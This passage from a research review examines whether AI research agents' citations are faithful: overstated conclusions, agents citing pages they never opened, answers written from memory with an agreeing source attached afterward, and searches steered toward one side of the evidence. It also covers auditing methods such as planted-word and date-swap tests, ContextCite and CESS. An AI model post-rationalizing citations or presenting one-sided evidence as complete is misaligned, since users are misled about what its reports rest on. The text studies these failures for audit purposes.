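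The agents may also have missed the qualifications because they hadn't read the sources in full; Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and telling them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of Luna's claims that scored 3 or more fell from 29% to 12%, and Sonnet's fell from 61% to 25%. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. The improved reports usually kept the same central conclusion but stated its limits.

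SmoothScore uses only the documents that the report cites, so an agent that never cited the unfavourable trial could get a perfect score.

### How far the scores depend on the judge

Nearly all these results rely on one language model to grade the work of another. To check SmoothScore, two of its authors scored 73 claims. GPT-5, the official judge, gave the same score as the first author on 56% of the claims and came within one point on 93%. The two authors agreed with each other about as often. But the first author gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, so some of the overstatement in the table above may depend on who is judging.

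The researchers then had two other models score the same claims, with these average results:

| Judge | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

Every judge ranked the three systems in the same order. The gap between Luna and Google's agent was even wider with Google's own model as the judge than with GPT-5, so bias by GPT-5 towards Luna, another OpenAI model, is unlikely to explain the ranking. The measured level of smoothing was much less consistent across judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Luna's level was almost as high as that of Google's agent with GPT-5 as the judge.

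Simpler checks have the same weakness. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The checkers rated from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported. When the researchers compared three of the checkers on 300 sentences, 60 to 80% of the citations flagged by one were passed by another.

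In tests against human labels, the strictest checker recognized only 25% of the claims that people had marked as supported, so many of the claims it flagged were actually supported. The most lenient checker recognized 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. Reading only the start of a source also made citations look several times worse, because the supporting passage might come later.

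Judge models can also be too lenient. Hwang and colleagues found that a judge model agreed with researchers 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on citation precision, and that the model was usually more lenient. Users who were told that 95% of a report's citations had passed a check could not interpret that number without knowing which judge the company had used and how strict it was. Showing them the passage behind each claim would be more useful, because they could read it themselves.

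Goo and colleagues propose a way to make an imperfect checker more dependable. Suppose people have labelled 99 citations as unsupported, and the checker scores how well each source seems to support its claim. The software uses the 90th-lowest score as its threshold. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. If the software flags every citation that does, it should catch at least 90% of the unsupported ones.

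The guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones. In the main experiment, the unsupported examples paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper, which the checker could easily reject. When the passage was on topic but did not support the claim, the checker caught 37% of errors at the same threshold instead of 90%. Setting a new threshold with harder examples restored the guarantee but gave human reviewers more citations to check.

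## Did the agent use the sources it cites?

A correct citation doesn't show that the agent relied on the source. An agent may have learned in training that a heat pump gives about three units of heat per unit of electricity, written that from memory, and only then cited a field trial that agrees.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. If the document did help cause the statement, changing the relevant facts in the document should change either the statement or the way the model arrives at it.

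Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The model retrieves one document that says Berlin is the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife, then answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may already have had the answer from training and cite the first document only because it agrees, in which case the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model makes the claim first and then attaches a source that seems to fit. A model that merely matches words might even cite the nightlife document because it contains "Berlin", and that citation would be wrong as well as unfaithful.

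A faithful citation looks the same as one that is correct but unfaithful, so a user can't tell them apart by following the link. The system's design sometimes shows which kind it produces. If a model writes its answer before retrieving anything and the software then finds pages to support it, none of the citations can be faithful. Anthropic's CitationAgent, which adds links to a finished report, is a less clear case because the research agents have already read the documents it goes through. It may well link a sentence to the page it came from, but it has to work out which page that was.

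### Planting a few words

To find out whether a model post-rationalizes, Wallat and colleagues try to lure a citation away from its source:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites them for its statements.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one statement and add them to a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. They run the model again and see whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

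The copied words are not evidence for anything, and the document the model first cited is usually still available. So a model that cites what it relied on should not change its citation.

They ran the test on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They planted the words in a document and measured how often the model cited it when the original statement reappeared. The rate was 12% for random documents, 57% for relevant documents that the model hadn't cited before, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

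These figures do not measure how often the model would have cited the altered document anyway. To control for this, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, also ran the model on the same documents without the planted words and subtracted the result. This control matters most for documents that the model already cites for another statement. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in such documents and counted every citation of them, the rate was 79 to 90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because they had picked documents that were already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the statement they had copied the words from, the planted words accounted for 11 to 20%.

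Their main measure avoids the problem by using documents that the answer did not cite. The control rate must be zero for these documents. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and the model would write the original answer again because the researchers set it to always choose the most probable next word.

In one case, researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon featuring the Joker. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among its documents.

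The table shows how often this happened, in per cent, on four sets of questions. The other three systems are search agents that different research groups trained from the same base model by rewarding it for giving the correct final answer.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
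| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training on correct answers did not measurably improve any of the agents. Only R-Search's result on RAGTruth differed from the base model's by more than chance would likely explain, and it was 3 points worse. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the training never rewarded the agents for citing the right document. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller improvement. The researchers also turned off the agents' search and gave every system the same five passages, and the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

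The much lower rates on RAGTruth are relevant because research agents also read mostly web pages. But RAGTruth's answers are longer too, and the researchers can't say whether the web pages or the longer answers explain the lower rates.

A moved citation proves that a few matching words changed what the model cited, but not that the model answered from memory. It may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and made a mistake only when it added the link. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage does contain words from the claim. They did not check individual cases to see how often this happens.

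A citation that doesn't change is also weak evidence that the model used the source. A model could answer "Berlin" from memory, look for a document that says Berlin is the capital, and ignore any words planted elsewhere. The 14% therefore measures how easily matching words attract a citation, not how many citations are unfaithful.

### Changing a fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether an answer came from the documents. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the documents, usually a year, replaced it with a false one throughout the documents, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false year must have got it from the documents, while one that repeats the true year has probably answered from memory. In one case, the altered documents gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire. The model correctly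 wrote that the empire began in 1037, but still cited two of the documents.

Six open models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that the test could decide. Within one model family, the share was 1.2% for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. The answers did not indicate which ones came from memory. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the documents.

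The rates depend heavily on how the researchers change the year. At first they left the true year in the documents' titles, where the models could still read it, and this roughly doubled the rates. The size of the change matters too. One model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the lower figure is the better estimate. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in the family gave the false year but added that the documents might be wrong, which is more useful.

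These rates are lower than most from the planting test, but that test measures whether a citation follows matching words, while the swapping test measures whether the answer follows the document.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a page supports a claim can't reveal that the model answered from memory, because the model will have picked a page that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary documents, but their experiment demonstrates it poorly. After the swap, the cited page contradicted the remembered answer, so a good checker should have detected the contradiction, but the four small checkers they used did no better than chance.

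### Taking a source away

Another way to test whether a source mattered is to remove it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) do this in *ContextCite* to look for the parts of a text that led a model to write a statement, whether or not those parts support it. Suppose a model misreads a sentence about insulated houses and makes a false claim about all houses. No source supports the claim, but someone who wants to correct the error needs to find the sentence that caused it.

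The simplest method removes one source at a time and measures how much this lowers the model's chance of writing the same claim. It fails when two sources support the same claim. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of writing a claim when given a field trial, an owner survey or both, but only a 10% chance when given neither. Removing only one leaves the chance at 90%, so both sources get a score of zero, even though the claim depends on them.

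ContextCite instead removes random combinations of sources. It then scores each source so that the sum of the remaining sources' scores predicts how likely the model is to write the statement. It measures this likelihood in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the statement divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 90% chance is about 2.2 in log-odds, and a 10% chance is about −2.2. In the example, the two combinations that include the trial average 2.2 and the two without it average 0, so the trial gets a score of about 2.2. The survey gets the same score. Because most statements depend on only a few sources, ContextCite also pushes small scores to zero, which reduces the number of runs it needs. In one example, it needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

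Researchers have since adapted the idea to search and to agents. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses removal to measure which documents affect an answer in AI search, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through several turns of an agent's conversation. Checking a long report this way would take a lot of computation, because the report makes many claims and each use of ContextCite in *Tokengeist* took 64 runs of the model over the conversation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs would be enough. These methods also need the probabilities the model assigns to its words, both with and without the documents. Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models don't provide these, so outsiders can't run such tests on most commercial agents.

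Without the probabilities, a researcher can still remove a document, have the model answer again and compare the two answers. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a question for which one cited document had little influence while seven uncited ones changed the output. This result is less striking than it sounds, because the paper measures influence by changes in wording and sets the threshold for "influential" so that about half of the documents will normally pass it. A document with a low score may also have made the answer more likely without changing its wording.

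Removal has a more basic problem with facts that the model learned in training. Without the document that names Berlin as Germany's capital, the model will still answer "Berlin", so the document gets a score near zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller studied this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) by training models on some documents and not on others. Four methods, including ContextCite, scored passages differently depending on whether the model had also learned their content, but couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of passage apart. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content.

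Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on claims they had sorted with their swap test, and it identified the answers from memory no better than chance. The best methods they tried compare the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the documents. At most 45% of the claims these methods flagged came from memory, so a product that used them to label claims would be wrong about most of the claims it flagged.

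A model can learn a fact in training and not use it when answering. One model could produce 220 of the answers without any documents, but when given altered documents, it followed them in 191 of those cases. When a model has learned a fact in training and also reads it in a document, either would have been enough to produce the answer, so there may be no clear answer to which one it used.

### Looking inside the model

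Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied which internal calculations lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, to cite a source. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If a copied value made the model more likely to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence, that part of the model affected whether it cited.

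The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. An early part of the model in effect marks the repeated name, and later parts carry the mark forward. Although the question was identical in both runs, copying the internal value for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's internal state when it gives the answer was not among the strongest influences.

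Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may answer and determine whether to cite in parallel, partly separate processes. When they strengthened the parts of the model they had identified by 20%, it added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. A process that matches names would also fit the Ledger case, where the planted words put the actor's name into a passage that already mentioned the Joker.

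But they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They did most of this work with one document at a time. On harder questions with several documents, strengthening the same parts raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Nobody yet knows whether larger models cite the same way.

### Did the agent open the page?

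For commercial agents, the log is often the best available evidence, and it may record whether the agent opened a page before citing it. Singha Roy and colleagues counted how often this happened in the systems whose overstated conclusions they had measured. Each range covers four sets of questions.

| System | Share of cited links opened |
|---|---|
| QUEST (open model) | 29–74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16–30% |
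| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible |

In 45 of its 65 reports on one set of questions, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. What it wrote about them could still have come from its search results, which contain text from the pages. Those results typically gave it 585 characters, roughly a hundred words. That may be enough to find a figure, but probably not the conditions under which it holds. Other search tools return much more. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a GPT-5.4 agent received up to 10,000 characters of each page with its search results, so it could read all of a short article without opening it.

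Outsiders can't always use this method to see how much an agent has read. Anthropic encrypts the text of its search results, so the figures for the Claude models count only the pages they fetched in full. The models may have read a lot or very little of the other pages. The table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models read more of their sources than Claude does. Google's interface returns the finished report and its links but no browsing steps.

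A high figure can mislead too, because when QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and passes on only a summary and some extracts, selected to fit the goal QUEST gave for the visit. Logs can also be easy to misread. Singha Roy and colleagues found that counting only the separate "open page" and "find in page" actions in OpenAI's records would have missed about three-quarters of the page openings.

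A log of all the text the model received would expose some unfaithful citations, because a citation can't be faithful if none of the page's text reached the model. If the text did reach it, the log would show only that the model could have used the page.

### Does it matter if the claim is true?

A user who only wants true claims has some reason not to care whether the agent used the sources it cites. A good trial supports a sentence regardless of how the agent came to write it. People often cite sources they didn't rely on, too. A doctor may look up a reference for something she learned as a student, and that doesn't make the reference any worse. Relying on a source can even make an answer less accurate. When Abbas and colleagues changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the documents they supplied, one model repeated the false date, while a model that ignored the documents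 would have been right.

But a source is weaker evidence if the agent chose it because it agreed with what the agent had already written. In the earlier example, a website reports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so its agreement raises a user's confidence from 50% to 80%. That holds if the agent consults the site before deciding what to write. If the agent instead writes the claim first, then searches up to ten independent sites of the same quality until one agrees, it will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, but it will also find one 89% of the time if the claim is false. The same link should then raise the user's confidence only to 53%.

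Faithfulness also matters if she wants to control what the report relies on. She might tell the agent to ignore figures from heat pump manufacturers. An agent that relies on its sources would then have to find other figures, and its conclusion might change. An agent that answers from memory could repeat a manufacturer's figure from its training and link to a neutral page that quotes it. She would see no manufacturers among the links and reasonably assume the agent had done what she asked.

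## What did the agent leave out, and could it have changed the conclusion?

The heat pump report can mislead even if every citation is correct and the agent relied on every page it links. Suppose the first page the agent opened described a trial in which bills fell. The agent then searched for more about savings, opened several pages that also reported savings, and stopped without reading the trials in which bills rose.

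Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, call this evidence selection bias. They treat the pages an agent reads as a sample of the available evidence. The sample is skewed because what the agent reads early affects what it searches for next, which results it opens and when it stops. This skew could explain the one-sided answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found, but an agent could also read both sides and write up only one.

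### How early findings steer a search

In a separate study from Amazon Web Services, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this steering directly. They wrote 1,000 fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents each, so that no model could answer from memory and the researchers knew which documents were right. A typical question was who directed an invented symposium in 2003. Ten models searched these worlds for answers.

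In one experiment, the first page of search results always held the same three documents. The researchers changed only whether the document naming the wrong person came before the one naming the right person. With the wrong one first, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong name more often, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. The tenth failed to respond too often to give a clear result. When the researchers instead pasted the full evidence into the prompt, the order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models. The agents in the search version had only three actions each, so part of the effect may come from having little chance to search further.

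A user's guess can have the same effect. In another experiment, the user said she believed the answer was a particular person, which was wrong, and asked the agent to check. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Its searches changed, and the share of runs in which its results included any evidence against the guess fell by 55.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened the opposing evidence about as often as they did without the guess, yet their accuracy fell by 15 and 21 points. Three other Claude models showed no detectable effect. A list of retrieved pages would therefore have exposed the problem in Luna's runs but not in Haiku's.

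Earlier steps towards a dead end can also keep an agent on the wrong path. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier search steps. After ten irrelevant steps, Qwen3-Next switched to the productive line of search in 87% of runs, but after ten steps towards a dead end it switched in only 23.5%. Most other models showed a much smaller drop.

Telling GLM-5 to look for evidence against its current answer raised its accuracy by 30 points, although it opened opposing documents hardly more often than before. With the same instruction, MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. So the number of opposing pages an agent opened is a poor measure of how fairly it weighed them. These documents were only about 17 words long, and the effects may be larger or smaller on real web pages.

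### Estimating what all the evidence supports

To measure selection bias, Xiao and colleagues compare what the agent reads with a candidate pool, a set of documents fixed before the search begins. Each document has an evidence score from −1 to 1. The sign shows which side of the question the document supports, and a score further from zero means stronger evidence. The target is the average score of the whole pool. The agent reads only some of the pool, so the average score of what it reads may differ from the target.

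The method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), estimates the target from a single search. It has four steps:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The average of these predictions is the starting estimate.
2. Each time the agent reads a document, the auditor subtracts the predicted score from the actual score.
3. The auditor divides this difference by N × p × s. N is the number of documents in the pool, p is the probability that the agent would pick this document in this round, and s is the probability that the search would last until this round.
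4. The auditor adds up the results, divides by the maximum number of rounds, and adds the answer to the starting estimate.

Dividing each document's weight by the probability that the agent would pick it corrects for the agent's preferences. If the agent was three times as likely to pick one document as another, the first gets a third of the weight of the second. Pollsters weight their samples the same way when they have reached too many retired people.

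Suppose there are ten studies on whether heat pumps lower bills. Five support the claim and score +0.6 each, and five oppose it and score −0.6 each, so the pool's average is 0. The agent always runs four rounds, reading one study in each, and may pick the same study more than once. In every round, it picks each supporting study with probability 0.15 and each opposing study with probability 0.05.

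The agent draws three supporting studies and one opposing study. Their plain average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.3, which suggests that heat pumps lower bills. If the prediction for every study is 0, the correction starts from an estimate of 0. Each supporting study then contributes 0.6 ÷ (10 × 0.15) = 0.4, and the opposing study contributes −0.6 ÷ (10 × 0.05) = −1.2. The corrected estimate is (3 × 0.4 − 1.2) ÷ 4 = 0, which is the true average.

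That draw is the most likely one, but the agent could have made others:

| Supporting and opposing studies drawn | Probability | Plain average | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 32% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 1 | 42% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 21% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 5% | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.4% | −0.6 | −1.2 |

Over many searches, the plain average comes to 0.3 and the corrected estimate to 0. In any one search, though, the correction can be far off. When the agent draws two studies of each kind, the plain average is right and the correction makes it worse. In the bottom row, the corrected estimate even falls outside the scale of −1 to 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction, about half in their main tests, and cap the estimate at −1 and 1. This makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

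Early stopping needs a separate correction. If the agent had a 50% chance of stopping before the fourth round, a study it read in that round counts double, to make up for the half of searches that would have ended before then.

### When some documents are out of reach

Weighting can't make up for a document that the agent had no chance of reading, so the method gives an interval instead of a single number. Suppose two of the five opposing studies are behind a paywall, and the other eight of the ten studies average 0.15. If both missing studies scored −1, the average of all ten would be −0.08, and if both scored +1, it would be 0.32. A user who saw that interval would know that the missing studies could reverse the conclusion.

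The interval is only useful if the agent can reach most of the pool. Its width is twice the share of documents the agent couldn't reach, and the full scale is 2 wide. Xiao and colleagues simulated a search that could reach 3.6% of the pool on average, so their interval covered about 96% of the scale. It contained the right answer in all 16,000 cases but ruled out almost nothing.

An auditor also can't assume that the documents the agent couldn't reach resemble those it could. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a systematic review, covered 341 reports that were available only through subscriptions or similar barriers. Most were irrelevant, but 45 met the review's criteria, and these differed systematically from the open literature in what the review was measuring. An agent that reads only free pages would have missed that difference.

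### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. The questions' pools held 3,169 studies in total, and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched each pool for four rounds. The researchers also reordered each pool, putting either the supporting or the opposing studies first, to see how far the estimate moved.

They then connected the method to Open Deep Research, a public research agent, and had it search for evidence on 36 debate topics. The main results from this test use only the first two documents the agent selected. Both tests use the scale from −1 to 1, and lower numbers are better.

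| Test | Estimate | Average error | Change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews | Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Medical reviews | Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 |
| Medical reviews | CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Debate topics | Average of documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Debate topics | Predictions alone | 0.240 | 0 |
| Debate topics | CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 |

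CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical questions and by 60.1% on the debate topics, compared with the average of the documents read. It reduced the effect of document order by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively.

The debate result is less impressive than it looks. An average of two documents is a crude estimate and easy to beat. The predictions the agent made before reading anything had an error of 0.240 on their own, so they account for nearly all of the improvement. On the medical questions, the predictions alone did worse than the plain average, but combining them with what the agent read helped.

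In a further test on the debate topics, which allowed up to ten rounds, a much simpler method had a smaller error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310). The simpler method moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. CESS was less sensitive to document order in 10 of 28 comparisons at equal accuracy, with no detectable difference in the other 18. When the researchers matched the methods on sensitivity instead, the simpler method was more accurate in 10 comparisons and CESS in 3. The evidence that search order distorts what agents read is therefore stronger than the evidence for CESS as a remedy.

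### Correcting the estimate doesn't explain the agent

Suppose one search of the ten studies starts with the supporting ones and another starts with the opposing ones. The plain averages might be 0.3 and −0.3, a gap of 0.6 that comes entirely from the order. A perfect correction would turn both into 0, as it should, but the corrected averages would no longer show how strongly the order affected the agent. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any method that gives the right average for the pool however the agent searches, the difference between two estimates can't show how differently the agent searched.

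Measuring the agent's behaviour requires changing it and observing the result. The researchers did this in 4,800 searches on the medical questions. They replaced the agent's choice of documents with a random choice in half of the searches, and its decision to stop with a fixed ten rounds in half, so that all four combinations occurred. When they repeated the runs, the effect of the agent's choices was moderately consistent, but the effect of its stopping was not. As the proof predicts, differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the effect of the agent's choices, at 0.24 for one model and 0.27 for the other.

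The homeowner and a regulator would therefore need different tests. She wants to know what the studies show about bills, which she could learn from a corrected estimate. A regulator who suspects an agent of favouring its maker's business partners would have to rerun searches with the agent's choices replaced. A company couldn't dispel that suspicion by publishing accurate corrected estimates, because the estimates would look the same whether its agent was fair or biased.

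### Could anyone audit a commercial agent this way?

Someone would first have to define the pool of sources the agent could have used. In the experiments, the pool came from existing datasets, but nobody has a list of everything on the web about heat pumps. If the auditor uses the pages the agent retrieved, the audit covers which pages the agent opened and when it stopped, but not whether it wrote bad queries. An outside list, such as the studies in a published review, would also test the queries, but many questions have no such list. Xiao and colleagues describe their target as the average of a chosen pool, which may differ from the true answer to the question.

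The audit also depends on how documents are weighted and scored. In the main tests every document counts equally, so six copies of a press release would count six times. The method allows other weights for quality or duplication, as long as the auditor sets them beforehand. The medical scores record only the direction of a study's result, so a trial in which bills fell by 2% could score the same as one in which they fell by 40%. If the pool is small, it is simpler for the auditor to have a model read and score everything in it. The medical questions had about 16 studies each, few enough to do this.

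The selection probabilities are harder to obtain. For the test with the public agent, the researchers replaced its search tool with their own, which recorded each document's selection probability in every round. A commercial agent uses a search engine that returns a ranked list, and a page ranked five-hundredth has almost no chance of being read. OpenAI's records show what the agent chose, but not how likely each choice was. An outsider could try to estimate this by running the same question many times and counting how often each page appears. In a simulation, probabilities estimated from visible features of the ranking worked about as well as exact ones, but nobody has shown this for a commercial agent on the open web.

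### How much do agents miss?

Simpler tests measure recall, the share of relevant sources that an agent finds. For *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, listed the 3,815 papers they cite, and gave each survey's topic to seven commercial research agents. OpenAI's o3 agent did best, finding 20.9% of the papers. Google's found 15.2%, Perplexity's 6.6% and Doubao's 3.2%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%, mainly because the agents listed more papers, including more that the surveys hadn't cited.

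A low score here doesn't prove a report is wrong. Two experts writing the same survey would not cite the same papers, and a reader with one question doesn't need all of them. The human list may also be incomplete. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that carries out meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. The agent included five of the seven studies in a human review, plus three that the review did not include. On closer inspection, two of those three were relevant.

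Medical questions have narrower criteria, so a missing study is more likely to matter. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, dental researchers found 23 relevant articles by hand in 13 to 15 hours. ChatGPT's research agent found 11 of them in 19 minutes. A user who saw 11 correctly cited articles would have had no reason to suspect that 12 were missing.

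Some of these gaps arise before the agent judges a source at all. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped or could have helped their own projects. They then tested how well search systems could find those papers among 191,000. Search agents built on older models placed 42% of them in their top 20 results. Their search tool alone placed 48% there when it ran once on the original question. An agent built on the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%, although it may have seen the finished projects in training.

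The agents mostly failed because the right papers never appeared in their search results. Careless reading wasn't the main problem, since letting one of the agents read more than the abstracts changed its result by at most 4 points. Inspiring papers are harder to find than evidence for a claim because they may share few words with the question, whereas a trial that tests a claim about heat pumps will mention heat pumps.

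Agents also drop much of what they do find. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had seven models research broad topics in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The models averaged 55 to 119 retrieved pages, 9 to 30 requests to open a page and 8 to 20 valid citations per report. The researchers also checked thousands of specific connections between topics. Of those that the retrieved material fully covered, 47% were not fully covered in the report.

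Much of this is ordinary summarizing, because a report can't include everything, but the losses were uneven. GLM 5.2 kept 84% of the connections that involved the main topic directly and only 30% of those three steps away from it. A condition such as "only in houses with large radiators" may well be several steps from the main topic. None of these studies measured whether the missing material would have changed a conclusion, which is what the homeowner most needs to know.

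### What systematic reviewers disclose

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A systematic review tries to find and assess all the studies on a narrow question, and its readers need to know what the reviewers left out. PRISMA, a widely used set of reporting guidelines, asks reviewers to include a flow diagram that counts the documents at each stage of selection. An example in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* begins with 1,333 records from databases. The reviewers removed duplicates, screened the remaining 1,092, read 34 in full and included six.

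The diagram also shows the main reasons for excluding documents that the reviewers read in full and, if software was used, how many records people and software each excluded. A separate box counts documents that the reviewers wanted but couldn't get. According to *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, it covers cases where the reviewers had no access to the journal, an author didn't reply or a link was broken.

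A research agent could copy most of this:

| Count in a PRISMA flow diagram | Equivalent for a research agent |
|---|---|
| Records found | Search results returned for each query |
| Records removed before screening | Duplicates, and results that code filtered out before the model saw them |
| Records excluded on title or abstract | Results that the model saw but didn't open |
| Reports not retrieved | Pages behind a paywall or a broken link |
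| Reports excluded after reading, with reasons | Pages opened but not cited, with reasons |
| Studies included | Pages cited |

The log could supply every number in the agent's diagram, and the self-report could supply the reasons. The diagram would also need a box that PRISMA lacks, for pages the agent cited without opening. *AutoSynthesis* already produces a PRISMA-style diagram showing how many studies it retrieved, screened, found eligible and included.

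Automation might even improve on human practice. *PRISMA2020* describes an assessment of systematic reviews which found that only half included a flow diagram and that the diagrams were generally of low quality. In *Chapter III* of the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that publishes health reviews, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) suggest that Cochrane's reviews are more complete partly because its writing software prompts authors for each item. They also warn that good reporting can't improve poor conduct, so a perfect flow diagram wouldn't show that an agent had searched well.

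### Which exclusions are worth listing

The homeowner can't tell from counts whether any of the 28 documents that the reviewers read and rejected would have changed her mind. Under a separate PRISMA item, reviewers should name the studies that seem to meet the criteria but were left out, and explain why. An example in EQUATOR Network's *16b. Study selection* comes from a review of drug-coated balloons for reopening leg arteries. It names seven excluded trials, including two that tested stents instead.

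Cochrane EPOC's *Which studies should be included in the “Characteristics of excluded studies” table?* (2017) advises reviewers to list the excluded studies that a reader might expect to find in the review, those that another review of the same question included, and those on which the reviewers disagreed or were unsure. It says that listing everything they screened is neither practical nor helpful, and that one reason for each listed study is usually enough.

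The same rule would suit a research agent. Few people would read a list of several hundred unopened search results, and the few that matter would be hard to find. A short list could name the pages the agent opened and found relevant but didn't use, along with those it tried but failed to open. Each entry should give the page's main finding and the reason for leaving it out. For example, an entry might read, "Field trial in Finland: bills rose in a third of homes. Not used because the homes were poorly insulated." A reader whose own house is poorly insulated would see that the trial is relevant to her.

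Including the findings would also let her see a pattern that she could miss from the reasons alone. If bills rose in six of the seven trials on the list, she should be suspicious even if each exclusion sounds sensible. Systematic reviewers guard against biased exclusions by publishing their criteria in a protocol before they know the results. An agent has usually seen a study's result by the time it decides whether to use the study, so it can easily find a fault in the ones that don't fit its conclusion. It could state its criteria in the research plan that some products already show the user for approval, then refer to those criteria when it explains why it left out a page.

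To find pages that the agent never retrieved, a user could compare its log with a list of sources that someone else collected. For example, she could check whether the log includes the trials cited in a recent review of heat pump trials. If it contains only two of the review's fifteen trials, she has good reason to distrust the report, however well the agent cited those two.

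## Which sources do agents favour when several are available or they disagree?

If an agent opens a regulator's page and a homeowner's post that give different efficiency figures for the same heat pump, it will often choose one figure without telling the user why. Researchers can still find out what the agent favours by changing one thing, such as the name attached to a page, and checking whether the answer changes.

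### When sources contradict each other

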